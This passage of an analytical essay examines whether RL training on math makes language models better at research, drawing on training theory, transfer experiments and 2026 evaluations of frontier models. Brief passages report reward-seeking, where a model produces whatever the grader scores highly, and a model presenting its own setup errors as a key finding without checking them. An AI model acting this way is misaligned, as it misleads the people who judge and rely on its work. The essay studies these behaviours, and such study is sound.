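These results support a middle position in the dispute. Training can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves within a fixed number of attempts, and it can do either by reweighting strategies the model already has. However, the theory can't rule out that training also creates new strategies, because it assumes a fixed set of strategies that each start with some chance of being picked. Experiments can't easily settle the question either, because zero successes in 1,024 attempts shows only that the true success rate is probably below 0.29%.

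In research, losing coverage matters most where a program can check the results. A proof checker can check thousands of attempts at a theorem, so a lab could miss discoveries if training removed the rare strategy that an open problem needed.

### Learning an algorithm from nothing

The strongest evidence that training can go beyond reweighting comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025). They turned Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a small programming language that no model could have seen. In one family of problems, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of these problems and solved none of them.

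Ordinary GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress because no attempt succeeded, so the team started with partial credit for each test passed. Progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. Almost nothing changed for about 450 more steps, and then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

This ability may not be new. If all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems failed, the starting model's average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000, but it could still have had a strategy that very rarely worked. The prompt also explained the language and gave an example, so the model had the information it needed and had to learn how to combine it. In practice, though, the trained model could do something that its starting model could not, and the reward made the difference. Yue and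 colleagues' conclusion is too strong if it means that no training recipe could have achieved this.

On a harder family of Manufactoria problems, partial credit never led to a complete solution. Practice on related problems did, but only when those problems had a similar structure. Learning to recognise patterns of colours worked, while practice on equally difficult problems that treated the colours as binary numbers did not help.

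Sun and colleagues then tested how far a learned skill transfers. They trained the same model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside containers. It learned to solve 70–85% of new problems of the kind it had trained on and 50–75% of slightly harder ones, but very few of the hardest. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, such as a container that both rotates and moves. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever.

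If research works the same way, training should help most with projects that extend or combine known methods, and least with those that need a new kind of idea. Training would also need some form of partial credit, since complete successes are rare. Sun and colleagues suggest rubrics and step-by-step checkers, but a rubric is a much weaker guide than a set of tests, because a research plan can meet half its criteria and still be worthless, while a program that passes half its tests at least partly works.

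Research also requires giving up on an approach that isn't working. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this in a game where a familiar tool, a key, usually opens a chest but sometimes fails. Reinforcement learning taught the models when to switch, and closed 74–95% of the gap in reward between the starting model and perfect play. But when successful switches were rare in training, reinforcement learning strengthened the preference for the key, and the trained model did worse than the untrained one. A math dataset in which the first approach usually works could have the same effect on a model that later does research.

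In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues studied transfer in the other direction and found a similar loss. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model SFT and then reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, with no math problems. On a set of hard olympiad problems, SFT added seven points to pass@32 and reinforcement learning added another six. Reinforcement learning produced longer chains of calculating and checking, but made the model less likely to propose a hypothesis or go back and try something else. When the team added a bonus for unusual correct solutions, the model recovered from mistakes more often and pass@32 rose another seven points, to 36%. The original reward therefore caused the loss of exploration, and a better one could prevent it.

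### Rewards that carry no information

Sun and colleagues needed a carefully staged reward to teach something new, but Qwen models can improve at math even when the reward is random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models mostly did not benefit from random rewards.

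The Qwen model often reasons by writing out a short program that it doesn't run, and this tends to give better answers. Training with random rewards made it do this more often, and Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to that increase. They argue that the increase happened because GRPO limits how much one update can alter the probability of a token, and this limit favours whatever the model already tends to write. Without the limit, random rewards should change nothing, because on average they push equally for and against every response.

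Another possible explanation is that random rewards made it easier for Qwen2.5 models to recall answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that these models could complete many MATH-500 questions from their opening words, so the problems were probably in their training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped.

Either way, the strategy theorem can't account for the result, because a reward that ignores correctness favours no strategy over another. The experiments suggest that a rise in a Qwen model's score after math training may have little to do with what the math problems taught, and most studies of transfer use Qwen. But the effect of random rewards doesn't explain every gain from math training. In the Huawei experiment on open-ended answers, random rewards barely changed the average, while math training more than doubled it.

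If math training mainly brings out habits from pretraining, its value for research depends on what those habits are. Published papers contain many derivations and finished arguments but few records of failed attempts or of how researchers chose their questions. On this theory, math training should improve the parts of research that people write down in full and do little for the rest.

### Staying close to the starting model

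Another group of theories explains why reinforcement learning on math usually leaves other abilities intact. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues measured how much training changed the internal activity of their Qwen models. They recorded the activity in each layer as the models read the benchmark questions. They then reduced this activity to its two main directions of variation, averaged over layers, and calculated the distance between each trained model and the starting model.

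Reinforcement learning moved the model 8.5 units on math questions and 3.5 on other reasoning questions. SFT on solutions with full reasoning moved it further, by 19.2 and 6.7 units. The words that became more likely after reinforcement learning were largely connecting words such as "but" and "so", while SFT also shifted many words unrelated to the problem.

Huan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning transfers better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it changes the model less internally. But on the non-reasoning benchmarks, where the SFT model did far worse, the measured internal changes were almost equal for the two methods, at 36.9 and 38.2, which is a problem for this explanation. A second measure, based on the models' output probabilities, separated the methods more clearly. The SFT run also used a much higher learning rate, which would by itself move the model further.

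That second measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. Using this measure, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that how much a model forgets depends on how far its outputs on the new task have moved from those of the starting model. Among the ways to do well on a task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model, because it learns from responses that the model already gives.

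The first illustration shows how this works. For a choice among strategies,

KL divergence = sum over strategies of new P × ln(new P ÷ old P).

Splitting the probability equally between derivation and search gives a divergence from the starting model of ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.92. Always using derivation gives ln(1 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.61. Both models use only strategies that math rewards, but the model that uses both stays closer to the starting model and can still do a task that needs search. The strategy theorem predicts that reinforcement learning would produce this model. SFT on a teacher that always derives would produce the model that only derives.

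Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they could calculate how to reach full accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence, and they built an SFT dataset to do so. Training on this dataset caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that staying close to the starting model reduces forgetting, whatever the training method. It also fits the earlier finding that imitation does less harm when a model learns from its own solutions.

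*RL's Razor* implies that a model that already knows how to design experiments should keep most of that knowledge through math training, but it gives no reason to expect the model to get better at designing them. Even if the model's behaviour changes little on average, one rare behaviour can change a lot, as the lost sorting solution shows.

### Which behaviours varied training favours

Several papers from late 2026 borrow from the mathematics of evolution to predict which behaviours will become more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait through a population. For a model choosing among fixed responses, it is

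change in average trait = covariance between the trait and growth in probability,

where growth is a response's new probability divided by its old one. A trait can therefore spread without earning any reward itself. In a simulated model, a trait that the reward function ignored became more common whenever it was correlated with good responses, and less common when the correlation was negative. Math training could strengthen or weaken a habit such as asking for missing information in the same way, although the verifier checks only the answer.

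How fast a behaviour grows also depends on how common it is to begin with. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the push that a behaviour gets from one batch of GRPO training is

push = learning constant × share of attempts with the behaviour × average advantage of those attempts.

A habit found in 40% of attempts with an average advantage of 0.5 is reinforced ten times as strongly as one found in 1% of attempts with an average advantage of 2. The Beam report applies the formula to behaviours relevant to safety, but the same reasoning would apply to a valuable but uncommon research habit, such as repeating an experiment because its result looks too good.

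*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments over tricks that work in only one. The prediction comes from a framework that breaks down the change in a trait into the separate training pressures behind it.

Training on more environments can favor general strategies over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose a developer splits 1,000 updates evenly among the environments. A trick that works in only one can be reinforced in 500 updates if there are two environments, but in only 10 if there are 100. A strategy that works in every environment can be reinforced in all 1,000 updates in both cases. The variety of Surge's office tasks may have helped the training transfer for this reason.

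Checking one's work is a strategy of this kind, but so is *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what the grader will score highly and produces that. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simpler mathematical model, finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes, roughly according to a power law. In experiments with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that reward-seeking can also increase in real models as reinforcement learning continues.

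Reward-seeking does little visible harm on math problems, because the best way to earn reward from an accurate verifier is to get the right answer. In research, graders are often wrong about what is good, so seeking reward can differ from doing good research. Training on many kinds of checkable tasks may therefore give a model both general skills that help it do research and a general tendency to produce research that looks good to whoever is judging it. The rubric-trained research planner may be an early example, since its own grader and an outside judge came to rate its work differently.

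## How models strong in math perform at research

Most of the models in these experiments were too small to do research, so the theories' predictions about research remain largely untested. The systems that lead in math in 2026 can attempt research, and several organisations have measured how well they do. These measurements are mainly useful for judging whether math scores predict research ability.

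### From benchmark problems to open problems

Tier 4 is the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced a model of that name that scored 97.6%, up from 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch revised the tier after launch, so the early and late scores aren't strictly comparable, but a revision can't explain most of a 90-point rise.

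OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a large collection of results on previously unsolved problems, released on October 6, from a model that the company had not yet made public. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. 42% of the problems have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. One paper settles whether an algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, a question that mathematicians had answered for whole numbers in 1970.

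The 372 problems are about 9% of those the model tried, a high rate for open problems. The failures matter little because a computer or a careful reader can identify the correct proofs. A set of 4,000 research plans with 372 good ones would be much less useful because the good ones would be harder to identify.

Mathematicians had already found these questions and stated them precisely, so the model also didn't have to decide what was worth proving. It did have to find methods, some of which are new. A 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how the primes are spaced, proves a new sieve (a tool for studying primes). But the paper describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found on a tiny scale that a model could combine skills it had practised but rarely came up with a qualitatively different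 one.

OpenAI calls the system behind these results an "internal frontier model" and doesn't explain how it was trained. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the proofs come with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. We therefore don't know how much special training in writing proofs the model had. But a model evidently doesn't have to specialize in math to do research-level math. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose product that OpenAI sells for office work and programming as well as science, helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best previous figure was 240.

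### Research tasks inside OpenAI

On November 18, OpenAI published measurements of how its own researchers use AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

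Researchers chose which tasks to hand to an agent, so these tasks are not a sample of everything researchers do. In its September report on the same subject, OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need, had an AI classifier judge whether each one succeeded, and counted only those with an outcome it could establish. It updated the method for the November comparison. Excluding uncertain outcomes probably removes many of the most open-ended tasks, such as suggesting a direction for a project, because it is hard to say whether the agent succeeded. The figures therefore describe research work that someone can check, where we would most expect training on checkable problems to help.

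OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, and success rates vary widely by type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. If a tenth of all tasks had moved from serving code to monitoring, the overall success rate would have risen by 5.4 points without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who saw the agents improve may instead have given them harder work, in which case the true improvement was larger than the measured one.

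According to the September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention, so agents completed more than twice as many of these tasks with help available as they did alone. This is consistent with OpenAI's modest definition of the "automated research intern" it says it now has. The company means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

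The September report used a scheme from Epoch AI to sort agents' work into phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the tokens agents produced. This measure understates planning somewhat, because deciding to drop a project takes far fewer tokens than writing a training script. Still, OpenAI says people continue to set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. We can learn little from its success rates about how well agents would make these decisions themselves.

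### Grading models as employees

In a round of tests published in October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do and graded the results by the standard it applies to people (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

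Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. This percentage is not comparable with a FrontierMath score, which counts only problems that a model solves completely. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work at this level, so both models would score zero if only fully acceptable work counted.

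That zero depends partly on which tasks were in the test. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, no model will pass many of the remaining ones, however much work AI has taken over. The partial scores and the list of removed tasks show progress better than the number of complete passes.

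The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities without first examining the blank answers. Token limits have caused the same confusion throughout the research on transfer, where a model that runs out of tokens can look like one that can't reason.

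In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including two newer ones. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

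Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's general index of benchmark scores, so the index did not predict the 17-point gap. Conversely, in the October round, GPT-6 Astra did no better than Fable 5.1 at Epoch's work, even though it had set the record on Epoch's math index, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. With only 11 tasks in October and one attempt at each, a difference of a few points would mean little. A 17-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, though repeated attempts would show how much chance contributed.

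Models also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent that rates its first draft above a better alternative has no reason to revise it, and a model with the same bias that replaced human judges in training would reward worse work.

Other recent tests are consistent with this. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence on InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, that it cannot yet. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks in 11 professional fields, including biology, chip design, alignment and AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, even though that field is close to math.

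### Protein design and laboratory tests

Protein designs can be checked by laboratory tests, without relying on a person or a model to read the work. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had its general-purpose models design proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job usually given to specialised biology models. A useful protein has to attach, or bind, to a chosen target molecule. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News (2026), which summarised a report in *Nature*.

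This result is better evidence of a general ability than another benchmark score, because the proteins were new and a well-written argument can't change a laboratory result. However, the general-purpose models worked with specialised models, which supplied some sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. We can't tell how much of the 11% came from GPT-6.2's reasoning without a comparison in which the specialised models worked alone.

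The success rate is close to the 9% in the October math release, and it is useful for the same reason, because a laboratory can test a batch of designs and keep the ones that bind. The people running the study chose the goal and the targets, so the protein design task was much closer to proving a given theorem than to deciding what a biology group should study next. The result does show that a model's ability to solve well-posed problems extends beyond math and code to a field where checking a solution takes far longer than running a program.

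### Better work at the same math score

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra allows another comparison because it includes scores for successive models from two companies. Terminal-Bench Science tests scientific work at the command line, and OpenAI lists AutomationBench under professional work.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
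| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0 | 97.6 | 73.2 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 21.4 | 52.6 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1 | 41.4 | 26.9 | 17.4 | 31.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 37.3 | 57.9 | 52.6 | 44.5 | 55.8 |

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have the same Tier 4 math score, but Fable 5.1 scored more than twice as high on Terminal-Bench Science and nearly twice as high on AutomationBench. Opus 5 has the lowest math score of the five models, yet it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on all three other benchmarks.

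Tier 4 may have been too easy by then to separate the strongest models, and harder problems might show that Fable 5.1 is also better at math. That would not explain Opus 5, which scores well below the ceiling.

GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in every row of the table, as we would expect if one underlying ability were rising. But its improvements outside the table were very uneven. Its score on LifeSciBench, a life sciences benchmark, rose only from 59.9 to 60.3, while its score on OpenAI's internal data science tasks rose from 30.5 to 40.9. Math results therefore help somewhat in predicting what a new model will be able to do, but someone who knew only about the 14.6-point gain on FrontierMath could not have predicted a gain of 42 points in one kind of science and almost none in another.

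### Why none of this isolates math training

Nobody outside the leading companies can run a controlled training experiment on a frontier model, and the published results don't come close to one.

In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. It also describes "targeted training for professional environments", so the model's gains at professional work could come from practising that work. OpenAI also mentions training the model to select only the context that matters for a document, a skill unrelated to math. Scores in math and research could therefore have risen together because OpenAI trained for each separately.

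The results also come from different systems. An unreleased model produced the October proofs, OpenAI's researchers used whatever agents they had at the time, and Epoch tested commercially available models. A model that had solved hundreds of open problems might do better at Epoch's tasks than the models Epoch tested.

OpenAI's researchers also spent much more on agents during the period. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices by mid-August, and $2,400 by October. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI says the recent increase can reflect more activity, more expensive models and changes to the software around them. Each of these could raise the success rate on research tasks without any contribution from math training.

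A company could measure what math adds much better by training two versions of a mid-sized model, one with math in its reinforcement learning and one with other checkable tasks in its place. Graders who didn't know which version was which would then score both on work like Epoch's. Without such a test, explanations for why research ability lags behind math have to be based on patterns in the results.

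### The case for a common ability

Some researchers think that training on checkable problems builds a reasoning ability that works on almost any task. Wei and colleagues concluded this from training on bug fixes, and Xiaomi suggested something similar about its coding agents. OpenAI seems to take the same view of science, since it describes its models' protein-design ability as "intrinsic". If this view is right, research ability should improve some time after math ability, as models learn to apply what they can already do.

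The best evidence for transfer is how widely the strongest models have improved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, mentions that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. He also describes a test in which the business professor Ethan Mollick asked the model for original academic research. Mowshowitz calls the result interesting and useful. Mollick calls the model "jagged AGI", meaning a general intelligence with conspicuous gaps.

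However, the successes in physics and protein design are in tasks that resemble math, with a definite goal and a way to recognise success. They support the claim that reasoning carries over to well-posed problems in other subjects, but not that it carries over to choosing problems, where Epoch found the models weak. The Claude scores also fit the theory poorly, because if math scores were a good measure of a common ability, Fable 5 should have been ahead of Opus 5 at most kinds of hard work.

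One could keep the theory by treating the ability to work for a long time with tools as a separate skill, which math problems neither require nor train. That would fit the results for software agents. But developers would then need to train that skill directly, so the theory would lose most of its appeal to them.

### Judgement and what rewards it

Another explanation is that models' judgement lags because training seldom rewards it. Hong and colleagues come close to this view, noting that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train for the benchmark. In their test, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. A verifier for math problems can't reward a model for noticing that an experiment isn't worth running. According to the strategy model from the previous section,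 a habit can become rarer if math training doesn't reward it.

GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the token limit is a good example. The information in a math problem is always sound, so training on math rewards a model for drawing conclusions from what it is given, not for suspecting that errors in its own setup produced the information. An agent that had practised on thousands of experiments, some of them deliberately broken, might have caught the mistake.

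In OpenAI's figures, agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at code that serves models, even though the code is fairly easy to test for correct output and speed. Monitoring seems to require more judgement, because the agent must decide whether an odd pattern is a real problem. Serving code probably requires agents to understand a large and fast-changing system, while an agent monitoring a run knows where to look and sees many similar cases. Familiarity, scale and the amount of context may matter as much as whether a program can check the result.

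Claude Fable's scores also suggest that models' judgement can improve. If Epoch used the same tasks and criteria in both rounds, Fable's average rose from 65% in version 5.1 to about 82% in version 5.2. People graded this work by hand, and much of it was open-ended. Anthropic may have rewarded such work directly, with human preferences or written rubrics. Rewards for judgement are noisier than those for math, though, and models learn from them less reliably.

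A model with an average score of 82% may still rarely produce work that meets every criterion. If a piece of work must meet ten criteria and the model has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all ten only about 14% of the time. It would need about a 93% chance on each to succeed on half of its attempts. Real criteria aren't independent, and the last few may be the hardest, so a company may have to keep checking the work for longer than it would expect from the average score.

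### Dividing research into checkable parts

Whether math training transfers to research may not matter much, because developers could turn research into tasks that a program can check and train on those directly, as the rubric experiments did for written plans and replications. OpenRSI, an early-stage project with academic partners, is building test environments with such tasks. It gives an AI agent the human recipe from an influential open project in model development as a starting point, then uses a fixed verifier to measure whether the agent can improve on it. OpenRSI is an evaluation, but a developer could use the same verifiers as rewards.

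Reinforcement learning on research tasks can take far more computing than on math problems. One of OpenRSI's sample tasks, on reinforcement learning for a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, uses 20,864 Nvidia H100 chip-hours per run. If every attempt were a full run, GRPO with 16 attempts per problem would need about 334,000 chip-hours for one update on that task. A math verifier needs only seconds. Developers could use smaller experiments instead, but they would again be relying on transfer, from small experiments to large ones.

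Someone also has to choose the recipe, the measure of success and the starting point before such a task exists. An agent could become excellent at improving a known recipe without learning when to abandon it. Its improvements might also exploit the verifier, as can happen in any training with a fixed reward.

Supporters of this approach could reply that a company doesn't need to automate every part of research to gain a great deal. If agents take over part of the work, the overall speed-up is

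speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left to people + share done by agents ÷ agents' speed relative to people).

If people spend 20% of their time choosing questions and judging results, and agents do the remaining 80% of the work ten times as fast, research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would make it five times as fast, unless they could also take over some of the judgement. In its September report, OpenAI similarly expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

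A lab might get around this limit by trying many mediocre ideas and keeping the ones that work, rather than relying on taste to pick good ones, much as OpenAI did with 4,000 math problems. This is plausible for experiments that need little computing, such as small changes to a training recipe. It is less plausible for experiments that occupy thousands of chips, and OpenAI names computing power as another limit on its progress. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, as did the need for someone to decide which ones deserved more computing.

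I find this argument the most convincing of the three for the near future of AI research, because much of that work is writing code and running experiments with numerical results.

 It is weaker for fields where a result takes months to arrive, or where people disagree about what counts as one.

### Forecasts for automated research

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that the core challenge is keeping people involved along the way, rather than "getting there" itself. OpenAI says that humans are still central to AI development (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

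The November figures allow a rough check of the date. For tasks of two to four hours, the odds of unaided success grew from 23:77 in March to 46:54 in October, a factor of about 2.9 in seven months. For tasks of four to eight hours, they grew by a factor of about 3.6. If the odds kept growing at those rates for another 17 months, the success rate would reach about 92% in both groups by March 2028.

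An agent with a 92% success rate would be a very capable assistant, but not yet the researcher Kahn describes. If a month-long project required 20 such tasks in a row and any failure ended it, the agent would finish only about 19% of projects alone. Agents that noticed and repaired their own mistakes would do much better, which is one reason their bias towards their own work matters so much. The extrapolation also covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate and whose outcome OpenAI could establish, so it leaves out most of the work of setting research questions.

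Outside forecasters give much later dates for a broader milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) said 2047.

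These dates don't directly contradict OpenAI's, since a company could automate AI research in 2028 while lawyers, editors and biologists still outperformed AI at parts of their jobs. But someone who strongly believes in a common ability would expect the two milestones to be close together, because a system that could choose and carry out its own research should learn most office work quickly. A gap of about 20 years makes more sense if each occupation needs its own training data and its own way to judge success. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and the October proofs. Asking the same people again would show how much the progress in math has changed their expectations for other work.
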